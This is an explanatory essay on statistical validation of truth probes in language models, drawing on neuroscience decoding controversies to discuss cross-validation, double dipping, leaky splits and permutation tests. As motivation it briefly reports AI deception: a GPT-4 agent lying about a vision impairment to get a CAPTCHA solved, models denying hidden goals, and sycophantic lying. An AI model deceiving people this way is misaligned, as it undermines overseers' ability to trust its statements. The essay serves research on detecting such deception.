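# Validating truth probes in language models: what brain decoding teaches

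## Brain decoders, truth probes and the claim they are used to support

A truth probe is a small classifier that predicts whether a statement a language model has just processed is true. Its input is the model's activations, which are vectors of some thousands of numbers that the model computes at each layer for each token (a word or piece of a word). On simple factual statements, truth probes often sort true from false almost without error. This accuracy is used to support the claim that the model represents truth.

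Since about 2001, neuroscientists have fitted classifiers, which they call decoders, to recordings of brain activity to predict what a person is looking at, attending to or holding in memory. For much of that time, they have argued about what a successful prediction shows about the brain. A probe is a decoder applied to an artificial neural network, so most of the objections neuroscientists raised, and most of the controls they devised in response, also apply to truth probes.

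### How a brain decoder works

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures changes in blood oxygenation in small cubes of brain tissue called voxels. In *Decoding the Brain*, Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017) explain decoding with an imaginary fMRI experiment. Over many trials, a volunteer in the scanner looks at two striped patterns, called gratings, that differ only in the tilt of their stripes. The experimenters want to know whether they can use activity in the visual cortex to tell the two gratings apart.

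The experimenters record each voxel's response on every trial and then choose which voxels to keep. Here they keep those in part of the primary visual cortex (V1), the first cortical area to process signals from the eyes. With $N$ voxels, each trial becomes a list of $N$ numbers, or a point in $N$-dimensional space. The trials for each tilt form a cloud of points, and the two clouds may overlap. The classifier draws a boundary between them. Most studies use a linear classifier, which gives each voxel a weight, adds up the weighted responses and compares the total with a threshold. The resulting boundary is flat.

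The experimenters fit the weights on some of the scanning runs and use the decoder to predict the tilt on the rest. They repeat this with different runs left out until every run has served as test data, which is called cross-validation. If the average accuracy is significantly above chance (50%), the tilt is decodable from those voxels.

Brain decoding started with *Distributed and Overlapping Representations of Faces and Objects in Ventral Temporal Cortex* (Haxby, Gobbini and colleagues, 2001), which compared patterns of brain activity by correlation, without fitting a classifier. Six people viewed pictures of faces, cats, houses, chairs, scissors, shoes, bottles and scrambled nonsense images, and each person's data were split into even and odd runs. A comparison counted as correct if, for example, the pattern for chairs on even runs correlated better with the pattern for chairs on odd runs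 than with the pattern for shoes on odd runs. By this measure, 96% of comparisons were correct. Earlier imaging work had looked for the patches of cortex that respond most strongly to one category, such as faces. Haxby and colleagues excluded every voxel that responded most strongly to either of the two categories being compared and still got 94%. They concluded that the representations of faces and objects are spread widely over ventral temporal cortex and overlap, though their analysis measured only whether the patterns differ reliably.

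Kamitani and Tong (2005), in *Decoding the visual and subjective contents of the human brain*, ran essentially the gratings experiment, with four people and eight tilts. With 400 voxels from V1 and its neighbour V2, the decoder's typical error ranged from 18 to 31 degrees across the four people, compared with about 53 for blind guessing. There was good reason to expect failure, because the voxels were cubes three millimetres on a side, while cells that prefer the same tilt sit together in columns that are at most half a millimetre wide in monkeys. A V1 voxel of roughly that size holds around 40,000 neurons, according to *Is neuroimaging measuring information in the brain?*, so one might expect it to respond about equally to every tilt. Kamitani and Tong guessed that each voxel would still respond slightly more to some tilts than others, and that a linear classifier could combine many of these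 small differences.

So the decoder extracted information from the voxels together that no single voxel showed, which is the method's great attraction. But a classifier that pools hundreds of faint signals does not reveal which property of the tissue produced them. Ritchie and colleagues point out that researchers still disagree about this even for tilt in V1, one of the best-understood cases.

### The same recipe for truth

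To build a truth probe, a researcher starts with statements labelled true or false, such as "The city of Paris is in France" (true) and the same sentence with another country (false). The model processes each statement, and the researcher saves one activation from it, usually from the residual stream, the vector at each token position that every layer of a transformer reads from and adds to. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, take it at the last token, as most studies do. In these models information passes only from earlier tokens to later ones, so the last position (in their data, always a full stop) is the only one with access to the whole sentence. Their main model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, has 32 layers and a residual stream of 4,096 entries, so each statement becomes a point in a 4,096-dimensional space at each layer. Choosing a layer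 is analogous to choosing voxels in a brain scan.

The commonest classifier is logistic regression. Write $h_i$ for the activation of statement $i$, $\mu$ for the mean activation over the training statements, and $y_i$ for the label, 1 for true and 0 for false. The probe's estimate is

$$p_i = P(y_i = 1 \mid h_i) = \sigma\big(w \cdot (h_i - \mu)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The weight vector $w$ has one weight for each entry of the activation, and $\sigma$ squeezes the weighted sum into the range from 0 to 1. Fitting means searching for the $w$ that makes the correct labels most probable, or equivalently the one that minimises

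$$-\sum_i \big[\, y_i \log p_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-p_i) \,\big],$$

usually with an added penalty on large weights.

The other standard recipe involves no search at all. It takes the mean activation of the true statements, $\mu^+$, and of the false ones, $\mu^-$, and uses the line between them:

$$\theta = \mu^+ - \mu^-, \qquad \text{score}(h) = \theta \cdot h.$$

Marks and Tegmark (2023) prefer this version in *The Geometry of Truth*, the paper that did most to popularise the idea of a "truth direction", because logistic regression tilts its weight vector to avoid interference from other features that overlap with truth. The vector may therefore point away from the direction along which truth varies. The tilt helps when the test statements come from the same population as the training statements, so in that case they restore it by scoring with $\theta^\top \Sigma^{-1} h$, where $\Sigma$ is the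 covariance of the activations within each class. Its inverse gives less weight to directions in which activations vary a lot within each class.

For classification, the choice of probe matters little. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) compares four kinds of truth probe on an 80/20 split and finds that logistic regression and a linear support vector machine (another way of placing a flat boundary) are the most accurate. The difference of means is reasonably accurate, and a small neural network is weaker. Accuracy peaks in the middle layers. The choice matters more when researchers want to interpret the probe's direction or use it to steer the model.

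The score should come from held-out data, statements that played no part in fitting or in choosing the probe. Many papers report it as AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which has a simpler meaning than its name: it is the probability that the probe scores a random true statement above a random false one. With $n^+$ true and $n^-$ false test statements and scores $s$,

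$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{n^+ n^-} \sum_{i \in \text{true}} \; \sum_{j \in \text{false}} \mathbf{1}[s_i > s_j],$$

where a tie counts as one half. Suppose three true statements score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and three false ones 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. Of the nine pairs only one is in the wrong order (0.4 against 0.5), so the AUROC is 8/9, or 0.89. Chance is 0.5. Only the order counts, so a probe can have an AUROC of 1 and still call every statement true because its threshold sits in the wrong place.

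Poulis and colleagues found that their layer 4 probe for statements like the one about Paris was already nearly perfect on held-out statements of the same form. But on negated statements, such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia", probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC of about 0. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance, while one near 0 means that a probe separates the classes almost perfectly but with the labels swapped, so whatever these probes had found reversed when a statement contained "not". Probes built the same way from the middle layers on carried over well to negated statements, but the score on the original form did not distinguish them from the earlier probes.

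### What the probes are for

Marks and Tegmark want a technique that determines whether a given model believes a given statement. They cite an agent built on GPT-4 that got a person to solve a CAPTCHA by claiming to have a vision impairment. In that case the lie was evident from the model's written reasoning, but a model may not write its reasoning down. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) gives a clearer example, in which two models each deny having a particular hidden goal and only one of them is lying. A monitor that reads only the text cannot tell which one. A probe might be able to, and it takes far less compute than a second large model that reads everything the first one writes.

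Researchers want truth probes to detect what a model believes, but the dataset labels record what is true. The labels match the model's beliefs only where those beliefs are correct, which is why Marks and Tegmark use only simple, uncontroversial statements. They acknowledge that, with this restriction, they cannot distinguish what is true from what is commonly believed.

Even someone who only wants a lie detector has reason to care what the probe picks up, because a probe that works on the kind of statement it was fitted on may fail on others. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) fitted probes in several domains and got AUROCs above 0.95 within each. But the probes fitted on ordinary true and false statements reached only about 0.55 on sycophantic lying, where a model abandons its own answer to agree with the user. Ritchie and colleagues use earlier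 writing on brain decoding by one of the paper's co-authors, the neuroscientist Nikolaus Kriegeskorte, as an example of the inference they reject.

### Choosing a probe to fit the question

Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky (2021), in *Probing Artificial Neural Networks*, brought the neuroscience debate to machine learning before the recent truth-probe papers. They highlight two design choices.

A decoder predicts the label from the activity, while an encoder predicts the activity from the label. Most probes, including truth probes, are decoders. A decoder ignores everything in the activity that is unrelated to the label, so truth could account for only 1% of the variation in a model's activations and still be perfectly decodable. An encoder would show how small that share is.

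The other choice is how expressive the probe may be, meaning how complicated a mapping it can learn. Neuroscientists call the danger of using too powerful a decoder "decoding from the retina". The retina's activity in some sense already contains everything a person can see, so a powerful enough decoder could recognise objects from it, yet nobody thinks the retina recognises objects. By a theorem called the data processing inequality, if each stage of a system depends only on the stage before, later stages cannot contain more information about the input than earlier ones. An unlimited probe could therefore decode from a model's first layer anything it could decode from the last. For example, it could learn enough geography to classify "The city of Paris is in France" as true from the words alone.

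The theorem applies to a truth probe with one qualification. It covers all token positions in a layer together, whereas the probe usually reads only the last one. At the input, that position holds a full stop and contains no information about Paris. The layers have to move information about the city there, so a rise in decodability from layer to layer can result from this transfer as well as from computation.

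Ivanova and colleagues' answer to how expressive a probe should be is that it depends on the goal, and they go through five.

| Goal | The question, asked of truth | Suitable probe | Limit on expressivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictability | Can anything predict truth from these activations? | Decoder | None |
| Comparing feature sets | Does truth or, say, plausibility explain more of the activity? | Encoder | None required, if the feature sets are comparable |
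| Guiding interventions | Which part of the activity should an experimenter alter? | Either | None required |
| Usability | Could later layers easily extract truth? | Decoder | Should mimic what later layers can do |
| Structure | In what form do the activations carry truth? | Either | The form of the probe is the hypothesis |

Much of the confusion goes away once it is clear which row of this table a paper belongs in. A deception monitor belongs in the top row, where there is no theoretical reason to restrict the probe to a linear one, and Hollinsworth and colleagues accordingly try a small transformer as a probe. Claims about a truth direction belong in the bottom two rows, where linearity matters to the claim but still needs to be justified. Neuroscientists like linear decoders because a downstream neuron could plausibly compute a weighted sum, but Ivanova and colleagues note that most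 layer-to-layer steps in language models are nonlinear, so a linear probe at best approximates what the next layer does. Poulis and colleagues justify their linear probe by citing earlier work that found truth to be linearly decodable. This is a sensible reason to expect the probe to succeed, but it doesn't establish what success would mean.

### Six claims inside one sentence

Researchers in both neuroscience and AI interpretability readily infer that a system represents whatever can be decoded from it. *Decoding Probing* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2024) treats the language model GPT-2 as a "brain" and decodes grammaticality from it. The paper adopts from neuroscience the principle that patterns of activity must represent whatever can be consistently decoded from them. Ritchie and colleagues call a slightly weaker version of this principle the decoder's dictum, and think it is false. *The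 Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) lists the same inference among the field's standard failures, in which a study measures whether a concept is linearly decodable and reports that the network computes it.

"The model represents truth" contains at least six claims, and they need different evidence.

1. The classes are separable in the fitted data. Some boundary of the chosen kind puts the true training statements on one side and the false ones on the other.
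2. The label is predictable on new data, better than chance, for statements the probe has never met.
3. It is predictable beyond relevant baselines. The same probe does worse on arbitrary labels, for instance, or on the activations of an untrained network.
4. The variable is truth and not a correlate of it, such as plausibility, popularity or the absence of a "not".
5. Later layers use it. The network has a readout of its own for this signal, and what it goes on to compute depends on the signal.
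6. The state represents truth. In the modest sense that Ritchie and colleagues adopt, an internal state represents something if it carries information about that thing and plays its part in the system because of the information it carries.

These claims run roughly from easy to hard, but a harder one can hold when an easier one fails. A network could make heavy use of a signal for plausibility, which would satisfy the fifth claim about the decoded signal and fail the fourth. Conversely, it could carry a clean signal for truth that nothing downstream uses. Most truth-probe papers lead with a good held-out score, which establishes the second claim for statements like those in the test set. The early-layer probes of Poulis and colleagues achieved such scores.

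### Where brains and models differ

Much of the difficulty in brain decoding comes from the measurement. fMRI records a signal from the blood, and Vilarroya (2013), in *The challenges of neural mind-reading paradigms*, lists the idea that this signal marks neural activity at all as one of the method's assumptions. The signal spreads several millimetres beyond the active cells, and small head movements blur it further. Researchers working with a language model have none of these problems. The activations they record are the quantities the model computes with, and the same statement produces the same activations every time, up to rounding. In *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021), Chris Olah lists as interpretability's first advantage that researchers can get the response of every neuron to as many stimuli as they like. Lindsay (2022), in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial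 Neural Networks*, proposes using artificial networks to test neuroscientists' own methods.

An experimenter can also overwrite a single activation in a model and see what happens to the output. This tests the fifth claim more directly than is usually possible in human brains.

Exact recording does not help support the fourth claim, though. If the true statements in a dataset sound more natural than the false ones, the activations will reflect that difference exactly, and the probe will find it. When Kamitani and Tong decoded tilt from V1, they could check their decoder against decades of single-cell recordings in animals, which had already shown that V1 contains neurons tuned to tilt. No such independent knowledge exists for truth in a language model. The tilt of a grating is also a property of the image itself, whereas the truth of a sentence depends on how the sentence relates to the world.

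Plentiful data has not entirely removed the old problem of small samples. Kamitani and Tong had between 160 and 192 trials per person and used 400 voxels. Ying and colleagues had about 1,200 statements for most of the kinds of truth they studied, and activations with 8,192 entries. Both studies had fewer examples than dimensions. In that case, barring exact coincidences among the points, a flat boundary can perfectly separate the fitted examples under any labelling, even a random one.

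## Held-out data and double dipping

School algebra shows why a flat boundary can separate a few high-dimensional points under any labelling. Take $n$ activations $h_1, \dots, h_n$ in $d$ dimensions and give each a target $y_i$ of $+1$ or $-1$ by tossing a coin. A linear probe hits every target exactly if

$$w \cdot h_i + b = y_i, \qquad i = 1, \dots, n.$$

This gives $n$ linear equations in $d+1$ unknowns (the $d$ weights and the offset $b$). If $n$ is at most $d+1$ and the points are in general position, meaning that no three lie on a line, no four on a plane and so on, the equations have a solution for any outcome of the coin flips. In a plane, a straight line can separate three such points by colour under any colouring, but it cannot do this for some colourings of four points.

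A linear probe on the 4,096 entries of Llama-3.1-8B's residual stream can reach 100% training accuracy on 2,000 statements even when the labels are random. A perfect fit is guaranteed for up to 4,097 statements. Beyond that, the chance of one falls slowly, and at twice that number the probe can still perfectly fit half of all possible labellings. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) makes the same point about its own probe, which has 8,192 inputs and only 100 examples.

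Neuroscientists learned this lesson early. In *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience* (2009), Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues wrote that they knew of no case in their field of anyone scoring a classifier on its own training data. But a harder-to-spot error did spread. A researcher splits the data properly before fitting the classifier, but has already used all of it to choose the classifier's inputs. Kriegeskorte and colleagues call this double dipping.

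### Decoding a task from random numbers

Their demonstration starts with real fMRI data. Volunteers looked at pictures of objects and judged either whether each object was animate or whether it was pleasant. The experimenters wanted to know whether activity in the inferior temporal cortex, a region involved in recognising objects, reflects the object's category, the judgement task, or both.

They first used all the scanning runs to choose their voxels, keeping every one whose response differed between any two conditions at p < 0.001, without correcting for the number of tests. Then they split the data into odd runs for training and even runs for testing, and gave each test pattern the label of whichever training pattern it correlated with more strongly, much as Haxby and colleagues had done. They decoded both the category and the task with above 90% accuracy.

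Next they replaced the brain data with Gaussian random numbers and repeated every step. The results were equivalent. Among many noise voxels, a few will by chance respond more to one condition than another in both the odd and the even runs. A search over all the runs selects these voxels, so the same chance difference appears in both the training and test halves, and splitting the data afterwards cannot remove it.

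When the experimenters selected voxels using data independent of the test runs, accuracy on the random numbers fell to chance. On the real data, task decoding also fell to chance, while category decoding fell to about 75% and remained significant. The faulty analysis had produced nearly the same accuracy for category, where the effect was real but exaggerated, as for task, where the corrected analysis found no evidence of an effect.

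Selecting voxels can be seen as a crude kind of fitting, since dropping a voxel amounts to giving it a weight of zero. Selection is therefore part of training the decoder and must use only the training data. It overfits more when there are more candidate voxels and when they can be picked from anywhere. A compact cluster of neighbouring voxels, for example, overfits less than a scattered set.

Kriegeskorte and colleagues also checked how common double dipping was in 134 fMRI papers that five leading journals published in 2008. They found that 57 (42%) contained at least one selective analysis that was not independent of the selection, and another 20 gave too little detail to tell. They did not conclude that the papers' main claims were false, because those claims might not depend on the affected analyses, and only reanalysing the data could show whether a given distortion was trivial or large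 enough to invalidate the result.

### The quarrel over "voodoo" correlations

The same year, Vul, Harris and colleagues (2009), in *Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies of Emotion, Personality, and Social Cognition*, arrived at the problem from numbers that looked too good. One study of 13 people, for example, had reported a correlation of 0.88 between distress at social rejection and activity in one part of the cortex. Noise in either measurement weakens the correlation one can expect to observe:

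$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}} \sqrt{\text{reliability}_A \times \text{reliability}_B}.$$

Personality scales rarely have a reliability above 0.8, and Vul and colleagues estimated the reliability of a voxel's activity at about 0.7 or less. Even if the underlying relationship were perfect, the expected measured correlation would be at most $\sqrt{0.8 \times 0.7}$, or about 0.75. Yet many of the 274 significant correlations in the 55 papers they collected were higher.

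They asked the papers' authors how they had computed the figures, and heard back about 53 papers. In 28 of these, the researchers had correlated every voxel with the personality measure across people, kept the voxels with the strongest correlations, and then used the same data to report the correlation in those voxels.

The draft's original title called these correlations "voodoo", and the replies were sharp. *Correlations in Social Neuroscience Aren't Voodoo* (2009) defends the usual procedure as a single valid step in which the researcher tests every voxel in the brain and identifies those with a reliable correlation. On this account, the plot that follows only describes those voxels. Nichols and Poline (2009), in *Commentary on Vul et al.'s (2009) "Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies"*, call the argument overstated and trace it to points brain imagers already knew, mainly the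 need to correct for multiple tests. *Discussion of "Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies"* (2009) describes the phenomenon as a form of selection bias that is neither new nor specific to fMRI.

These replies support the claim that a correlation exists somewhere in the brain much better than the claim that it is as large as 0.88. People from both sides, including Kriegeskorte and Lindquist, then wrote *Everything you never wanted to know about circular analysis*, in which each answered the same questions separately. Nichols thought that circularity produced few false positives but that biased effect sizes were common. Vul guessed that a third to a half of published fMRI papers contained slight distortions, and agreed that extreme cases were uncommon. Lindquist was among the more tolerant of reporting effect sizes in selected voxels, but even he thought that training and testing a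 classifier on the same data invalidated any results that followed.

The distinction between whether an effect exists and how large it is matters for probes, because a probe's accuracy is an effect size. A paper that leads with an AUROC of 0.95 claims that truth can be decoded that well, and showing that some signal exists somewhere in the network does not support that number. Neuroscientists also still make the error. Ten years after the dispute, *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* (Makin and Orban de Xivry, 2019) still listed circular analysis.

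### How the error enters a truth probe

Someone fitting a truth probe must choose the layer, the token position, the strength of the penalty on large weights, the threshold, and sometimes which end of the direction to call "true". If they try all the options and report whichever scores best on the test set, the test set has become part of the fitting.

To work out what this does to a probe when the activations contain no signal, suppose the test set holds 50 true and 50 false statements.

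| Choice made after looking at the test scores | Expected accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| The better of the two signs | 54% |
| The best threshold | 56% |
| Ten misclassified statements dropped as "ambiguous" | 56% |
| The best of 32 independent layers | 60% |
| The best of 640 independent settings (32 layers, 4 positions, 5 penalties) | 65% |

The layer figure comes from the spread of the scores. With 100 test items, accuracy under pure guessing has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.5 / 100}$, or 5 percentage points. The largest of 32 independent draws from a normal distribution lies on average 2.07 standard deviations above the mean, which puts the best layer at about 60%. A single layer chosen in advance would reach 60% less than 3% of the time, and most researchers would call that significant. The chance that at least one of the 32 layers reaches it is about 60%. (A permutation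 test can correct for this search if it repeats the search on every shuffle.)

The sign can matter far more than the table suggests. Poulis and colleagues' early-layer probes had an AUROC of about 0 on negated statements. Anyone who flipped the sign after seeing that result would report a nearly perfect probe. The threshold, by contrast, affects accuracy but not AUROC.

Filtering is the easiest of these to do innocently. A researcher checks the statements the probe got wrong and removes those that really are ambiguous, but doesn't check the ones it got right as carefully. Researchers can avoid this by choosing a filtering rule beforehand and applying it to every statement, although the score then describes only the statements that pass.

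In practice, the layers of a transformer are far from independent. Each layer adds to the residual stream and leaves the rest unchanged, so neighbouring layers hold similar vectors, and probes fitted to them tend to misclassify the same statements. Suppose the scores of any two layers have a correlation of $\rho$. Each score then behaves like the sum of a part shared by all layers, which doesn't affect which layer scores best, and a private part whose standard deviation is $\sqrt{1-\rho}$ times that of the full score. With $\rho = 0.9$, the expected gain from picking the best of 32 layers shrinks from about 10 points to about 3. A larger test set also reduces the gain, to about 3 points with 1,000 statements and fully independent layers.

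### Nested cross-validation

The simplest remedy is to set aside a third portion of the data, a validation set, and use it to make every choice. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) does the equivalent with cross-validation inside the training set. It selects the earliest of 32 layers with the highest cross-validated AUROC, without using the separate evaluation sets.

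When data are too scarce for this, nested cross-validation gets more out of them by running one loop inside another:

1. Divide the statements into, say, five folds and lock one away.
2. On the other four, run an ordinary cross-validation for every combination of layer and penalty, and pick the winner.
3. Refit a probe with the winning settings on all four folds and score it once on the locked fold.
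4. Repeat with each fold locked away in turn, and average the five scores.

The average across folds measures the whole procedure, including the search, which may choose a different layer in each fold. Kriegeskorte and colleagues admit that repeating the selection in every fold is cumbersome for brain data, but for a probe on saved activations it takes a few thousand quick fits.

*Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) uses this method to predict, before a model writes any code, whether the code will be correct. Across 50 outer splits of 444 programming tasks, the inner loop chose layer 30 in 16 splits, layer 29 in 13, and various other layers in the rest. Test scores also peak at layer 30, but the scores of neighbouring layers are statistically indistinguishable from that peak, so it is not evidence that layer 30 has a special role.

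In real studies of language models, careless selection often inflates scores very little. *Character Information in Language Models* (2026), which probes twelve layers per model for information about spelling, finds an average gap of 0.001 to 0.019, depending on the task, between the best layer's accuracy and the accuracy when the layer is chosen on other folds. *Grounding Probes* (2026) reports that tuning one parameter on the evaluation data itself raises F1 (a score that combines precision and recall) by 0.016, compared with 0.012 when the parameter is tuned on one random half and scored on the other. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) concludes from differences of +0.005 and −0.026 that selection does not inflate its scores, but that comparison is weaker than it looks because its ordinary cross-validation used a fixed number of dimensions and so involved little selection.

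Double dipping can also inflate scores by a large amount. *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026) probes neural networks trained on brain recordings. Choosing the layer on validation data lowered the reported peak by 0.034 on average over 36 comparisons, and by 0.191 in the worst. In nine of them, an intermediate layer had seemed to beat the network's output but did worse under proper selection. Part of the reason may be that recordings differ a good deal from person to person, so a test set with few people behaves like a small one. In *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models*, Dingeto (2026) tried to read correct answers from a model trained to forget them, and nested cross-validation lowered the score from 0.39 to 0.30.

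Choosing a layer without using the test data keeps the test score unbiased, but that layer may still be a poor choice for other purposes. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026), the standard validation procedure picked layers 4 and 5 for two lie-detection probes on Llama 3.3 70B, which has 80 layers. Moving the layer-4 probe to layer 22 raised its AUROC on one evaluation from 0.645 to 0.862 and lowered it on another from 0.520 to 0.170.

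### Random splits that leak

All of this assumes that the test statements are independent of the training statements, and splitting a dataset at random does not ensure that.

Sharma, Sayem and Ibrahim (2026), in *LLM Hallucination Detection via Low-rank Multilinear Decomposition*, use datasets in which a model answers each question ten times and a probe must identify the wrong answers. If a random three quarters of the answers are used for training, the chance that all ten answers to a question are in the training set is $0.75^{10}$, under 6%. So about 94% of the questions have answers in both the training and held-out sets, and a probe can score well by memorizing which questions the model tends to get wrong. Sharma and colleagues therefore keep all the answers to a question in the same set. They also report an AUROC that compares only answers to the same question. A probe that gives every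 answer to a question the same score gets 0.5 on this measure, however well it does on the usual AUROC.

Names that appear in both the training and test statements can cause the same problem. If a probe learns that a particular person tends to appear in false statements, it will do well on test statements about that person, but what it learned won't help with statements about anyone else.

Leakage can also lower a score. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026) uses pairs of examples with nearly identical wording but opposite labels. When a random split put one member of a pair in the training set and the other in the test set, accuracy at layer 8 was 0.244, far below chance. Keeping both members on the same side of the split raised it to 0.56. The probe had learned the first member's label and wrongly applied it to the second. Truth datasets often have this structure, since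 many include both a statement and its negation. A paraphrase has the same label as the original, so leakage between the two inflates the score instead. In a dataset with both negations and paraphrases, the two effects could partly cancel, and a researcher could miss the leakage.

The standard solution is a grouped split, which keeps related examples on the same side of the split. The hard part is deciding which examples count as related. *FlashAttention with Statistics* (2026) links two source texts if at least 30% of the five-word sequences in the shorter one also occur in the other, and keeps linked texts together. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) splits one dataset in several ways. One split keeps all responses to a prompt together to test the probe on new prompts, and another keeps together all records linked by shared names, directly or through a chain of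 other records, to test it on new names.

The second kind of split is sometimes impossible. In statements like "The city of Paris is in France", Paris links France to every country that appears in a false statement about Paris, and each of those countries links to its own cities, so nearly the whole dataset becomes one group. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* sets a limit in advance and gives no estimate if the largest group holds more than 20% of the records. With city statements, a researcher might have to settle for testing on new cities in countries that also appear in the training data, and say so when reporting the result.

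Grouping does not always change the result, but finding out requires running the grouped split. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026), a probe detects errors planted in worked solutions. Keeping all versions of a problem on the same side of the train-test split changed the AUROC by at most 0.003 in each of five models.

### The EEG block-design dispute

The most damaging example of a leaking split comes from electroencephalography (EEG), which records voltages from electrodes on the scalp. In 2017 Concetto Spampinato and colleagues reported that they could tell from EEG which of 40 kinds of object a person was looking at with 82.9% accuracy, compared with 2.5% for guessing. Six people had viewed 2,000 photographs for half a second each. A series of papers then used the data, some to generate images of what people were supposedly seeing.

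The researchers showed the photographs in blocks, with all 50 of one kind in a row. They then split the photographs into training and test sets, so every test photograph came from a block that also supplied many training photographs. EEG signals drift slowly for reasons unrelated to the stimulus, such as changes in the skin or in alertness. Recordings from the same block therefore resemble each other whatever is on the screen, and a decoder can succeed by identifying the block.

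Li, Johansen and colleagues, in *The Perils and Pitfalls of Block Design for EEG Classification Experiments*, set out to show that this had happened. When they trained decoders on five people from the original data and tested them on the sixth, accuracy fell to chance. Differences between brains could explain that result, so they also recorded new data with the photographs in random order. Accuracy was then at chance even when decoders were trained and tested on the same person. Next, they gave each block of the randomly ordered photographs an arbitrary label unrelated to its contents, and decoders trained on unfiltered data identified the labels almost perfectly. Finally, they filtered the slow drift out of the original recordings, and the original decoder's accuracy fell from about 93% (the released code did somewhat better than the published figure) to about 32%.

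Palazzo, Spampinato and colleagues, who had collected the original data, replied in *Correct block-design experiments mitigate temporal correlation bias in EEG classification* (2020). They conceded that slow activity had inflated the 83% accuracy, and reported about 50% after filtering it out, but disputed most of the other criticisms. Li and colleagues had run sessions of over 23 minutes without breaks, compared with about four minutes in the original experiment, and Palazzo and colleagues argued that bored participants produce little except drift. They also ran a good test of whether drift identifies the block. If it does, decoders should still work during the ten seconds of blank screen between blocks, but they did barely better than chance there.

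But their 50% comes from the original splits, in which training and test photographs came from the same blocks. When they recorded their own data in random order, their decoders were at chance on the true labels too. They say the design suppressed the response to the pictures, which is possible, but neither of these two papers reports a decoder that beats chance once the kind of object is no longer correlated with the time of viewing. Repeating the session doesn't remove this correlation by itself. *Object classification from randomized EEG trials* (2020) criticises a later study that trained on one session and tested on another, because both sessions used blocks and the kind of object was still correlated with the time since the start.

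The way researchers prepare data can create blocks in a language model's activations, even though these do not drift over time. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* found that accidentally inserting the start-of-text marker twice changed a probe's results, and *Grounding Probes* found that a mismatch in numerical precision shifts the activations. If the true and false statements were processed by two scripts that differed in either way, a probe could learn to tell the scripts apart instead of detecting truth. Similarly, if the true statements came from an encyclopaedia and the false ones from a text generator, it could learn to recognise the source. A random split cannot expose these problems, because the same differences appear in both the training and test sets.

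### What a clean split licenses

A study avoids these errors by choosing the probe's settings on the training data, keeping related statements on the same side of the train-test split, and using the test set once. Its score then estimates how often the probe would be right on further statements from the same source, which is the second of the six claims inside "the model represents truth". How the statements are grouped determines whether that estimate covers new answers to old questions, new questions, or new names.

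The estimate holds for whatever the probe has latched on to, whether that is truth or how natural the statements sound.

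## Permutation tests and what above-chance accuracy shows

A probe that has found nothing will still sometimes score 60% on clean held-out data, just as a fair coin sometimes lands heads 12 times out of 20. A permutation test estimates how often luck alone would produce a score as good as the real one, using the researcher's own data and pipeline:

1. Run the whole analysis on the real labels and record the score.
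2. Shuffle the labels among the examples and leave the activations as they are.
3. Rerun every step that used the labels, including any choice of layer or penalty, and record the new score.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 $B$ times, and count the shuffled scores that are at least as high as the real one. Call this count $b$.
5. Compute

$$p = \frac{1+b}{1+B}.$$

If the labels are unrelated to the activations, the real labelling is one more random arrangement, and its score is equally likely to take any rank among the $B+1$ scores. The formula therefore counts the real labelling along with the shuffles. With 999 shuffles, the smallest possible p is 0.001, which means only that no shuffle scored as high as the real labelling.

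Step 3 takes the most computing, but cutting it short makes the test unreliable. If the researcher picks the best of 32 layers using the real labels, then refits only that layer for each shuffle, only the real score benefits from the search over layers.

The null hypothesis is that the labels are statistically independent of the activations. A small p-value is evidence against independence, but it does not show how strong the relation is or which property of the statements produces it.

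### Which labels may change places

The argument about ranks requires the labels to be exchangeable, meaning that under the null hypothesis every shuffled labelling is as probable as the real one. This fails when examples depend on each other. Suppose a test set has 40 questions with ten answers each, and the model gets each question either right every time or wrong every time. A worthless probe that gives all ten answers to a question the same score is in effect making 40 guesses. But if the researcher shuffles the 400 labels individually, the shuffled accuracies cluster as tightly as those of 400 separate guesses, and anything above about 54% looks significant at the 5% level. The worthless probe exceeds that threshold nearly a third of the time. Shuffling whole questions, so that the ten labels of each question move together, corrects this.

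Truth datasets often pair a true statement with a false one about the same fact. In a permutation test, the researcher can then toss a coin for each pair to decide whether to swap its two labels.

Allefeld, Görgen and Haynes (2015), in *Valid population inference for information-based imaging*, follow the same principle with brain data. They swap labels separately within each of five scanning runs, which preserves differences between runs. Keeping or swapping each run's labels gives 32 possible labellings. Swapping the labels in all five runs together doesn't change the accuracy, so only 16 of these are distinct. The smallest possible p-value for a single volunteer is therefore 1/16, or about 0.06, however well the decoder works.

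### Many layers and a dead salmon

A researcher who wants to test all 32 layers can let the shuffles account for the search. In each shuffle, they use the same shuffled labels at every layer and keep only the highest score. They then compare each layer's real score with this collection of maxima:

$$p_\ell = \frac{1 + \#\{\text{shuffles whose best layer scores at least } s_\ell\}}{1+B},$$

where $s_\ell$ is the real score at layer $\ell$. *Spatial frequency supports the emergence of categorical representations in visual cortex* uses this kind of correction on brain recordings, with 1,000 shuffles for each participant and the maximum accuracy across all the tests.

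With 100 balanced test items, a layer chosen in advance needs 59 correct to be significant at the 5% level. The best of 32 independent layers needs 66. Real layers resemble their neighbours, so the true threshold is lower. The permutation test accounts for this because the shuffles use the same activations. The simpler Bonferroni correction, which divides 0.05 by the number of tests, ignores the resemblance, so it is often too strict.

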